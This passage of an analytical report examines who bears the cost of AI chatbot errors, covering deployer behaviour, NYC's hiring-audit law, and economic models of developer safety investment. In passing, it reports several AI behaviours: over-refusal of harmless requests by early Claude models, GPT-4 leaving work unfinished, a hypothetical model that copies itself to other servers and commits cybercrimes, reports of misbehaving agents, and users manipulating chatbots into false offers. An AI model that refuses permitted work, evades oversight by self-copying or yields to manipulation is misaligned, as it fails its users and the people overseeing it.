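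A company can also make its failures less visible. If a chatbot keeps repeating the same steps until an unhappy customer gives up, the company records one fewer complaint and pays one fewer refund. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that Samuel Levine, who runs New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, accused companies of hiding behind technology to "stymie refunds".

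In October 2026 Levine's department proposed a rule against this that would require companies to tell customers when a customer service system is automated and let them speak to a person instead. The systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, adds that companies would have to connect customers to a person quickly when the chatbot can't help. The right to speak to a person would probably do more good than disclosure, which only warns customers to be careful, because a person can correct a wrong answer.

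Measures that reduce only blame can make real improvements less worthwhile to a deployer. Suppose chatbot errors cost an airline $40,000 a year in compensation and lost business. Better documents would cost $16,000 a year and halve the number of errors, saving $20,000, so the airline would pay for them. But suppose a $1,000 disclaimer would cut the airline's cost per error by a quarter, reducing the total to $30,000 a year. Better documents would then save only $15,000, less than the $16,000 they cost, so the airline would add the disclaimer and leave the errors alone. A court that gave disclaimers no weight would remove much of this incentive.

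### How many deployers test and monitor

Some of the best figures on deployers come from American hospitals, many of which use predictive AI to estimate such things as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an official brief based on a national survey, reports that 71% of hospitals used such tools within their patient record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of the hospitals using them had evaluated them for accuracy, 74% had checked them for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after launch.

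An academic analysis of the 2023 survey, summarised by MedTech Dive, found that 61% of hospitals with models had evaluated them. It called for more hospitals to test models on their own patients' data. The two analyses may count different kinds of evaluation, so the gap between 61% and 82% may exaggerate the improvement.

Even by the higher figure, nearly one in five of these hospitals did not check their tools for accuracy, although mistakes in hospitals can kill. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital can evaluate a tool badly or ignore the results. Hospitals have strict legal duties and employ people who are used to measuring outcomes, so most companies with a chatbot probably do less.

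*Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* reports that larger hospitals, urban hospitals and those belonging to a hospital group were more likely to test predictive AI locally for accuracy and bias. Customers of the leading supplier of patient record software were also more likely to do so, possibly because that supplier makes testing easier. If so, other suppliers could get their customers to test more by doing the same.

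The research firm Fifth Quadrant runs an annual index of how responsibly Australian organisations in general use AI, sponsored by the government's National AI Centre. In 2025, 58% of organisations were confident in their human oversight of AI, but only 23% had fully implemented it, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Turning Responsible AI into Practice*. At least three-fifths of the confident organisations had therefore not fully implemented it. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) describes a similar gap in testing, where organisations were sure they were rigorous but did little ongoing auditing.

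A company that fears blame will damage its reputation will still not spend more on safety if it thinks its chatbot is already under control. By 2026 Australian organisations seemed to have a more realistic view. Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance* reports that they rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average, close to what the index measured. They still needed to improve at monitoring AI in use, helping people it had harmed, and testing for drift, a gradual change in how well a system performs.

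Governments also have difficulty assigning responsibility. City & State (2026) reported in August that New York City had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on AI and still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

### New York's hiring law

Surveys depend on what organisations choose to say about themselves. Researchers could check some New York City employers more directly, because the city's Local Law 144 requires them to publish evidence of testing. Since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants has had to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and sex bias. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

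The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screening, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years, so compliance in that period gives some indication of how much care deployers take when enforcement is weak. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice for applicants, and 11 had done both. The true share of employers with a posted audit was probably lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers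 they already knew had posted one.

An employer with no audit has not necessarily broken the law. It may not use hiring software, or it may have decided that its software has too little influence on decisions for the law to apply. Employers make that judgment themselves, and two companies with the same software can reach different conclusions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software but not for jobs in New York City, which protected only applicants in the city from any bias in the software.

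Some employers seem to have tested their software and hidden the results. In a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise this, because a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors thought that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that level. Some employers may have replaced software after a bad result they kept private, but any that changed nothing reduced their exposure without reducing the bias applicants faced.

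The fines gave employers little reason to comply. One continuing violation could cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying that much would save only about $5,500 a year in expected fines by complying, and publishing a bad audit could cost it far more.

More audits appeared later, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 of them in 44 reports by early November 2024. Some of the results were unfavorable, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. But many audits were poor tests, because 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to whichever group would make the result worst, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. A milder assumption reduced that figure to 28%.

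Some audits could hardly have found bias. At least one auditor generated random scores for made-up applicants, and random scores average out the same for every group, however the real software behaves. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies. JetBlue and Pfizer, for example, posted results that probably came from the same underlying analysis, so applicants could learn little from either audit about that company's own hiring.

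The city was no better at spotting these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State comptroller's review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comptroller's office also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached the right department.

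Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine's department, which enforces the hiring law and proposed the chatbot rule, has more money and staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer service chatbots before the department contacts them.

The law's early years show that many deployers avoid publishing evidence that could hurt them. This is weaker evidence about companies that deploy chatbots, because rejected applicants usually aren't customers and seldom learn why they were rejected.

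### What a deployer can't control

Deployers who want to be careful have limited access to the systems they use. Most employers covered by the New York law rent their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the training data or the software's inner workings. The city put the duty on employers anyway, partly because it can regulate employers in New York but not developers based elsewhere.

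Companies that modify a model may also weaken its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, did this even when the examples were harmless. An airline that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails to improve its tone might unknowingly make it easier to manipulate. The airline might not think to test for this, because it knows only part of how the developer built the safeguards.

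A model can also change after the airline has tested it. Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version but eventually retire it, and a vendor may replace the model inside its product without the airline noticing. Either way, the airline has to test again, and small changes are hard to detect. The airline would need to try each version on about 9,500 randomly chosen questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 94% to 93%. With only 200 questions per version, a small shop could expect to detect a fall only if accuracy dropped to about 86%. Using the same questions for both versions would help, but someone would still have to grade the answers.

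### Is safety a property of the model?

Deployers have little access to the model, but there is still a case for leaving safety to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known argument for this in a 2024 essay, in which they rejected the idea that safety is a property of AI models. A model that writes an ordinary business email, for example, has no information about whether the sender will add a link to a fraudulent website. Whether refund advice is correct also depends on context. "You can claim within 90 days" is true at one airline and false at another, and training can't make a model reliably give the right answer unless it has the airline's policy.

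An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute takes a similar view and compares AI to flood defences. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion system to protect New Orleans, although weak public services had also contributed to the disaster. Likewise, the essay argues, a safer model may not prevent harm if the organisation using it has poor procedures. It recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI, but not systemic risks. It argues that neither developers nor deployers can be trusted to manage risk alone, and that they should bring in outside experts. It also suggests shared facilities, which could help small businesses that can't afford to test AI themselves.

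Readers of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raised several objections. One argued that developers can detect and reduce problems such as hate speech and bias in the model itself. Another asked what would happen if a model did something malicious that no user had requested. A third thought the essay had confused two claims, because the fact that a good model isn't enough to make every use safe doesn't mean that a model can't be dangerous in itself.

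A deployer can prevent simple errors with a filter. Aesthetify, for example, could block its chatbot from using the word *Facharzt*. Deliberate manipulation is harder to filter. A car dealership can block the exact words that Chris Bakke used to get his one-dollar offer, but the next customer will find different ones. Another reader compared a deployer's filter to a firewall, which has to understand the computers behind it to recognise an attack on them. By that reasoning, a filter that could recognise every dangerous request would have to be as sophisticated as the model. The dealership can limit the damage by giving the chatbot no power to make sales, but only a change to the model would make it harder to manipulate everywhere it is deployed.

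Each side is therefore right about different failures. Only the airline can correct its refund page. Both companies can help prevent an invented refund rule, the airline by supplying the right document and the developer by training the model to indicate when it lacks an answer. If a model behaves well in tests but badly afterwards, a deployer may have no way to find out until something goes wrong.

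For severe harms, the case for fixing the model is stronger. An airline can restrict its chatbot to questions about travel, so that nobody can use it to plan an attack. But someone who wants that help can try another company's chatbot that runs on the same model. The restriction protects the airline's reputation but does little to reduce the danger to the public.

### Well-known and obscure companies

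If fear of blame makes deployers careful, well-known companies should take more care than obscure ones, but none of the evidence from hospitals, Australia or New York isolates the effect of being well known. Larger hospitals test more, but they also have more staff. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, so being well known doesn't guarantee openness. However, some Fortune 500 companies may not hire in New York City, and there is no matching figure for lesser-known employers.

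A better comparison would be to ask chatbots from similarly sized companies, some well known and others not, the same questions and count the wrong answers. Counting published policies or audits would not be enough, because a well-known company also has more to gain from looking careful.

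## How deployers' losses reach the developer through prices

An airline that can't retrain the model behind its chatbot can still pay more for a safer one. If a developer can charge more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, it has a reason to improve the model even if no passenger has heard of the developer. The airline's losses would then matter to the developer even without public pressure, court rulings or contract terms that hold it responsible.

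Tsoy models how deployers' losses could reach the developer through prices in a market with one developer and several competing deployers. In the basic version, only the deployers pay for accidents, so the developer's only reason to invest in safety is the fees it can earn. The model uses no data from real companies, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the losses reaches the developer in practice.

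### Four stages

Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. It negotiates a fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add using its own data.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Each company anticipates the later stages. An airline invests in stage 3 because fewer costly chatbot accidents make each customer cheaper to serve in stage 4, so the airline can sell more. The developer invests in stage 1 because it expects the airline to pay for the improvement in stage 2.

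The developer's work benefits every deployer, unlike an airline's work, which benefits only that airline. But the airline's data is more relevant to its own business. A thousand real questions about its refunds will teach a chatbot more about those refunds than a thousand general examples of careful advice.

### Why a safer model earns higher fees

If the airline and the developer can't agree on a fee, the airline goes back to working without AI. The most the airline will pay is therefore what it gains from using the model, after paying for accidents and its own safety training. A safer model increases that gain, and the two companies split it according to their bargaining power.

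If the developer and the airline have equal bargaining power, the fee rises by 50 cents for every dollar that the developer's work saves the airline. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 deployers, a training fix was worth making if the developer received just 2.5% of the savings, so 50% would be more than enough. But the equal split is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual split.

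A developer pays for an improvement before it negotiates prices with deployers, who then pay according to what the improvement is worth to them, not what it cost. If a developer spends $100,000 on an improvement that saves its customers $150,000 in total, it gets back only half of that, $75,000. It will foresee the loss and leave the model as it is.

### How much each company invests

Each deployer's investment, *k*, follows this formula:

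k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

*K* is the level of safety the deployer wants. It is higher if accidents are expensive (*b*) or if higher costs would greatly reduce the deployer's profit (*A*), and lower if safety training is expensive (λ). β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The developer's investment is *n*, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well that investment carries over to a deployer's business. The deployer makes up the difference between the safety it wants and what the developer has already done.

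If deployers pay a flat subscription, the developer's investment is:

n = max(1, min(n_s, n_b))

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

Here *m* is the number of deployers, φ is the developer's share in the negotiations and λ_p is the cost of its training. When *n* = 1, the developer adds nothing to the model's basic safety. While deployers still do their own training, the developer's work saves them that expense, and n_s applies. Once they stop, further work by the developer reduces accidents instead, and n_b applies.

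Suppose a unit of training costs either side $1,000, and count money in thousands of dollars, so that λ and λ_p are both 1. Let β = 1, ρ = 1/2, φ = 1/2 and bA = 100. A deployer then loses $100,000 divided by its safety level. It wants a level of 10, because moving from 9 to 10 costs $1,000 in training and saves about $1,100 in accidents, while moving from 10 to 11 would save only about $900. Because ρ is 1/2, the developer's investment gives every deployer units of safety equal to its square root, so an investment of 16 gives each deployer 4 units.

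| Deployers | Developer's investment (n) | What it gives each deployer | Each deployer's own investment | Safety level of each chatbot | Total spending per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | $9,000 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | $6,900 |
| 100 | about 184 | 13.6 | 0 | 13.6 | $1,800 |

With four deployers, the extra fees would not cover the cost of any improvement. With 16, the developer would do a substantial amount of the work, and with 100 it would do all of it.

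With between 4 and 40 deployers, however, the passenger's chatbot doesn't get any safer, because each deployer provides one unit less of safety for every unit the developer provides. The companies pay less for the same quality. The developer provides more safety than the deployers would have provided themselves only when there are more than 40 of them.

This complete offset depends on Tsoy's assumption that the developer's and deployer's safety work are interchangeable. An airline can teach its chatbot not to give legal advice about cancellations, but it can't easily stop a determined customer from manipulating the model. If only the developer can correct a fault, deployers have no work to cut back, so any improvement by the developer makes the chatbot safer.

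### A benefit that no deployer will pay for alone

The 16 deployers and the developer would make more money together if the developer invested 64 units instead of 16. Each deployer would then need to add only 2 of its own.

| Developer's investment rises | Extra cost to the developer | Saving per deployer | Total saving | Extra fees for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 16 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 |
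| From 16 to 64 | $48,000 | $4,000 | $64,000 | $32,000 |

The second increase would save the deployers $16,000 more than it would cost, but the developer would lose $16,000 on it. If each deployer paid $1,500 on top of the higher fee, the developer would gain $8,000 and each deployer would still gain $500.

But each deployer would do better to let the other 15 pay. Their $22,500 would be enough to persuade the developer, and the deployer that paid nothing would gain $2,000 instead of $500. If they all reason this way, nobody pays. No deployer would cover the $16,000 by itself either, since its own gain is at most $2,000.

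This is a free-rider problem, and the deployers could solve it by negotiating as a group. Alternatively, Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. In the example, the developer would invest 64 if a subsidy covered half its costs, or if it had all the bargaining power and so collected the whole saving in fees.

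The free-rider problem wastes money here, but it doesn't make the chatbots less safe. Their safety level is 10 whether the developer invests 16 or 64.

### More blame may not improve the model

Suppose the public becomes much less forgiving, so deployers' losses from accidents quadruple at every level of safety. In the formulas, bA rises from 100 to 400, and deployers now want a safety level of 20.

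| Deployers | Developer's investment, before and after | Each deployer's own investment, before and after | Safety level, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 1 | 9, 19 | 10, 20 |
| 16 | 16, 16 | 6, 16 | 10, 20 |
| 100 | 184, 464 | 0, 0 | 13.6, 21.5 |

With 16 deployers, the chatbots become twice as safe, but the developer does nothing extra. The formula for n_s doesn't include the cost of accidents. As long as deployers add to the model's safety themselves, an extra unit of safety from the developer saves them a unit of training, however angry the public is.

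The extra blame costs each deployer $20,000, which lowers each fee by $10,000 and costs the developer $160,000 in total. But the developer couldn't have reduced that loss profitably by investing more, so its safety incentive has not grown even though its exposure has.

With 100 deployers, the developer does improve the model when the public blames deployers more for accidents. The deployers have stopped doing their own training, so the developer's work directly reduces their accidents, and that reduction is worth more to them when the public is less forgiving. Pressure on deployers is therefore most likely to influence a developer that has many customers who do little safety work themselves.

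### Competition between deployers

Tsoy finds that competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An airline that reduces its accident costs can win passengers from other airlines, which is a gain for that airline but not for the industry as a whole.

The size of this effect depends on how similar the deployers' products are. Tsoy measures similarity from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical products). At 0.5, an industry of 16 deployers that coordinated every decision, including the developer's, would choose a safety level of about 5 instead of 10. The earlier figure of 64 for the developer's investment assumes that the deployers keep competing.

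This doesn't mean that competition produces too much safety for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts companies' profits and the value customers get from their purchases, but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. When an appendix adds that harm, the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of it. The best level can fall if training prevents little of the harm, because companies use more AI when accidents cost them less, and the added use causes more harm.

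More competitors can also mean less safety. The examples above kept bA at 100 for any number of deployers, which assumes that the market grows with them. If the market stays the same size, each deployer has fewer customers and less to lose from accidents, while a unit of training costs as much as before. With a similarity of 0.5, the safety level would fall from 10 with four deployers to 6.4 with 16 and 5.8 with 100.

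### Does it matter who bears the loss?

Tsoy also considers what would happen if the law moved part of the deployers' losses to the developer without changing the total. The developer would raise the fees it charges deployers to cover the liability it had taken on, but nothing else would change, including how much each side invests.

If that is right, safety doesn't depend on whether customers blame the deployer or the developer, as long as the total loss is the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more usual view, based on the economics of accident law. If several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that shields one of them from the loss encourages that party to invest too little in prevention.

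The two views differ over what the companies can write into a contract. For this part of the analysis, Tsoy assumes that each deployer and the developer negotiate the deployer's safety training together with the fee, because a developer that shares the losses wants its customers to be careful. Tsoy also assumes that deployers know how safe the model is when they agree to the fee. If either side can put less effort into safety without the other noticing, the price can't reflect that side's effort, and it matters again who bears the loss.

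Increasing the total loss has a different effect from changing how it is divided. Extra liability for the developer generally leads to more investment if training can prevent the accidents. If training can't prevent them, the liability mostly reduces everyone's profits, and with them the amount companies are willing to invest.

### How a safety rule can make AI less safe

Putting pressure on deployers never reduces safety in Tsoy's model, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a market in which it can. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist, which could be a deployer or a vendor, adapts it for a particular use. They agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests. Revenue rises in proportion to the finished product's safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

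Suppose they share the revenue equally, and set the other constants in the model to 1. The developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. This looks harmless, because the product is already safer than that. The table shows what happens under that rule and under a weaker one:

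| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 | Minimum of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's improvement | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist's improvement | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.2 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Under either rule, the developer stops working on safety because it knows the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway and will do so as long as it makes any profit. With these numbers, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will have this effect however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share.

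Tsoy gets a different result mainly because the deployers behave differently before there is any rule. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 to safety however much the developer does. If the developer does less, the product is less safe and brings in less revenue, so the developer has a reason to keep working. The rule removes that reason by forcing the specialist to make up any shortfall. Tsoy's deployers always make up the shortfall, even without a rule, because they want a particular level of safety for their own sake. With 16 deployers, a required minimum of 9 would change nothing, since they already reach 10. A minimum of 12 would make each deployer invest 8 instead of 6, and the developer would still invest 16.

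The timing of negotiations also matters. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fees after it has invested, so it earns less if it leaves more of the work to deployers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share is already fixed, and the specialist alone pays for the extra work. Tsoy attributes the backfiring in their model to its simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining.

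Real deployers probably adjust some of their safety work to the model and keep some of it fixed. An airline that holds its chatbot to a target accuracy will do more safety work if the model gets worse. A small shop that installs a standard filter and does nothing more will add about the same amount of safety to any model. If most deployers are like the shop, a weak legal minimum for deployers could lead developers to put less effort into safety.

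Public blame is less likely than a legal minimum to backfire in this way, because it increases a deployer's loss from each accident without setting a standard that deployers must meet. An insurer that refused to cover chatbots below a certain accuracy would be more like the regulator that Laufer and colleagues describe.

Laufer and colleagues propose regulating both companies. If the developer had to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product had to reach 1, safety would double and each company's profit would rise from 0.188 to 0.25. Each would want to invest this much if it were sure the other would too, but without the rule, the specialist would earn more by doing less once the developer had finished its part.

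### If deployers can't see how safe a model is

As in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a developer can't charge more for safety that its customers can't see. In the example with 16 deployers, the developer would invest nothing extra, and each deployer would invest $9,000. The chatbots would be as safe as before, but total spending would rise from $111,000 to $144,000. With 100 deployers, the safety level would fall from 13.6 to 10, and total spending would rise from $183,000 to $900,000.

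Large deployers can compare models on their own customers' questions, as Ryanair did, but a comparison before signing doesn't guarantee what the supplier will provide later. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes a provider that can send each task either to an expensive, better model or to a cheaper, worse one. Its solution is to measure quality at every step and link payment to it, so that the provider earns more by using the better model, no matter when the customer decides to stop.

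If the customer leaves after the first failure and the contract always pays nothing at that point, the provider has no reason to bear the cost of the better model. An airline that only threatens to leave after one bad answer may therefore get worse service than one that pays for each good answer.

Deployers also need to know where a mistake came from. Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that help companies in other industries isolate and correct faults. An airline that can't tell whether an error came from the model or the retrieval system doesn't know which supplier to pay more for better quality.

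*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on ordinary products and reports that companies tend to take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Trout argues that insurers could help by certifying safety, because they lose money if they judge it wrongly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for such insurance. Still, American car insurers have done something similar by jointly funding an institute that publishes crash ratings, which let buyers compare cars they couldn't test themselves.

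### If the developer charges list prices

Small deployers usually pay a published price and don't negotiate. If that price stays the same when the model becomes safer, the developer earns more only by attracting or keeping customers. In Tsoy's model, every deployer already uses the AI, so a fixed subscription price would give the developer no reason to invest in safety.

A developer that can change its list price is in a stronger position. If all deployers valued safety equally, it could raise the price by their full saving and refuse to negotiate. In the example with 16 deployers, it would then invest 64.

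But deployers don't value safety equally. Suppose a safer model is worth an extra $50,000 a year to each of 10 airlines and $1,000 to each of 90 small shops. If the developer negotiated with each and got half of that value, it would earn an extra $295,000 a year. If it had to charge everyone the same price and wanted to keep the shops, it could raise the price by only $1,000, which would bring in $100,000. It could instead sell the safer model as a separate product at a higher price, but then the shops' customers would get the less safe one.

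The developer's investment also depends on how it charges. Developers often charge by the token, a small piece of text, so a deployer pays more as its chatbot produces more text. This fee makes each additional customer more expensive to serve, and the deployer loses some business to competitors, so the fee costs the deployer more than the developer receives. With 16 deployers and a product similarity of 0.5, the developer would invest about 10 under token prices, compared with 16 under subscriptions.

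### If there are several developers

Tsoy argues that competition between developers would lower their fees but not their investment in safety. An airline that could switch to another model would pay less, but it would still pay more for a model if it were made safer.

That reasoning holds only if each developer keeps the same number of customers. A developer invests less in safety when fewer deployers share the benefit, and competition divides the deployers among developers. If four developers split 100 deployers equally, each would serve 25 and invest about 39 instead of 184. The deployers would have to resume their own training, and the safety level would fall from 13.6 to 10. Trout finds the same pattern in research on other products. When companies must pay for safety research before selling anything, more competition leaves each with fewer sales to cover the cost.

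In Tsoy's version with several developers, deployers choose a developer before it invests in safety, so no developer can win customers by being safer. If deployers could compare models first and switch easily, a developer might invest more to take customers from its competitors. But it might also invest less to avoid releasing its model late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

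Some deployers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Tsoy's analysis, a deployer that does so has to provide any additional safety itself, because no developer collects fees for improving the model.

### If deployers differ

For the main results, Tsoy assumes that all deployers have the same costs and the same amount to lose. Tsoy drops this assumption in an appendix and finds broadly similar behaviour, but the appendix's formula has a surprising implication for the deployers that fear blame most.

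Suppose a developer serves 15 small shops that each want a safety level of 3 and a famous bank that wants a level of 20. With the other numbers as before, the developer would invest about 11, which gives every deployer a level of 3.3. The shops would add nothing, and the bank would add 16.7 units itself. Without the bank, the developer would invest about 10.4, so the bank has almost no effect on the model, even though it has by far the most to lose. If the bank's potential losses doubled, the developer's investment would stay the same, because the bank would still do its own training.

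The bank could have more influence if no other developer could provide what it wanted, or if the bank was large enough to demand particular changes as a condition of buying. Whether large customers actually make such demands is an empirical question.

### If the harm is severe

Tsoy's results apply only to errors that become steadily less common with more training data. Fees would give the developer less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because deployers won't pay to avoid losses that fall on other people or exceed the deployers' own assets. The developer would therefore receive a much smaller share of the benefit from preventing a severe harm than from preventing false refund advice.

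Fees also can't reward a developer for preventing harm from a model that nobody has bought yet. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

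## Whether developers change their models in response to deployers

An airline that wants a safer model can make safety a condition of the contract, move to another developer, or complain to the one it has. In Tsoy's bargaining model, the developer works out in advance what its customers will pay for. It is hard to tell whether real developers do this, because contracts are private and developers seldom explain why they retrained a model. The clearest evidence is a few announcements in which developers say they changed a model to meet business customers' needs. These changes mostly address inaccuracy, manipulation by outsiders and unnecessary refusals, all of which cost deployers money directly.

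### What business buyers ask for

The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Their reasons for changing models included security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%).

Safety ranks first only narrowly, and "security and safety" is a broad category. It would include a company that changed developers to keep its customers' data private, even if its new chatbot gave as many wrong answers as the old one. Menlo also had an interest in the result because it had invested in Anthropic, which markets itself as a careful developer.

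The paperwork that buyers collect suggests that data protection is a large part of what they mean by safety. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page that the University of California, San Francisco, wrote for its staff, points them to OpenAI's privacy policy and its SOC 2 and ISO security certifications. For these certifications, an outside auditor checks how a company protects information, not whether its model will give a patient the right dose. The page also links to OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, not how they performed in tests.

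Some buyers write requirements for the model's behaviour into their contracts. The banks in Norhashim's account of the Singapore roundtable negotiate specific terms with developers, though Norhashim doesn't say whether any developer retrained a model as a result. The US government has the most public requirement. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because a model doesn't comply, the supplier has to pay for the model's removal.

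The order gives a developer a financial reason to change a model, which most deployers' contracts don't. But a powerful buyer's requirements may have little to do with preventing harm, since a model could satisfy the order and still help someone attack a power station.

### How often buyers switch

Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and larger companies for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had made no change. Menlo found that respondents changed models mostly for better performance and rarely for lower prices.

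Supplier changes are a crude measure, because many companies use several models at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 37% used five or more, up from 29% a year earlier. An airline with two suppliers can send fewer questions to the one that makes more mistakes without closing an account. The firm also found that switching was becoming harder because companies had built long automated processes around one model's behavior, which is the problem Hopkins and colleagues described.

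Even rare switching could influence a developer. In the earlier example, a training fix costs $500,000 and the developer has 1,000 deployers. If each deployer pays $100,000 a year and half of that is profit, stopping ten from leaving would cover the cost of the fix within a year. Those ten are 1% of the developer's customers. If 11% of customers would otherwise change suppliers every year, the fix would need to retain one in eleven of them.

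The developer would have to know why deployers left. An airline that changes models because the new one is faster, cheaper and slightly more accurate doesn't tell its old supplier how much each of these mattered. If most departing customers mention performance, the developer will probably spend its money on performance. Accuracy is arguably part of performance, so this could still reduce false refund advice, but it would do little to improve a safeguard that customers never notice.

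### Complaints that changed a model

In late 2023 people began complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy. When they asked it for a program, they would get an outline, with comments telling them to write the rest themselves. OpenAI said publicly that it had heard the feedback, that the change wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix. On 25 January 2024 it released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo for businesses that build on its models, which it said was meant to reduce this laziness.

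In this documented case, complaints led to a different model within about two months. But both businesses and ChatGPT's own users complained, so the case doesn't show what the businesses could have achieved alone. Any paying customer would also notice this fault immediately, which isn't true of most false refund advice.

Complaints about refusals had a similar effect. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude sometimes declined harmless requests because of an alarming word. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones did so much less. In February 2025 it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

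Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, is the case where it is clearest who asked for the change. Anthropic announced the models in June 2025 and said it had built them using direct feedback from its government customers. It listed several differences, including that the models refuse less often when working with classified information. These customers were deployers who asked for fewer refusals, and Anthropic produced a different set of models for them.

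A complaint can also reach the developer without giving it enough information to act on. In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported that its answers had become worse. Anthropic later published a post-mortem tracing this to three faults in the systems that run its models. Its own tests had not detected the problem, and the reports were inconsistent because the faults affected users differently. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Deployers that want their data kept private therefore make their complaints harder to investigate, unless they send examples.

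Many users post their complaints in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They come from the programmers' site GitHub and two discussion forums, and an AI model sorted them:

| How serious the reported incident was | Reports | Share |
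|---|---|---|
| Negligible, with no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, with irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

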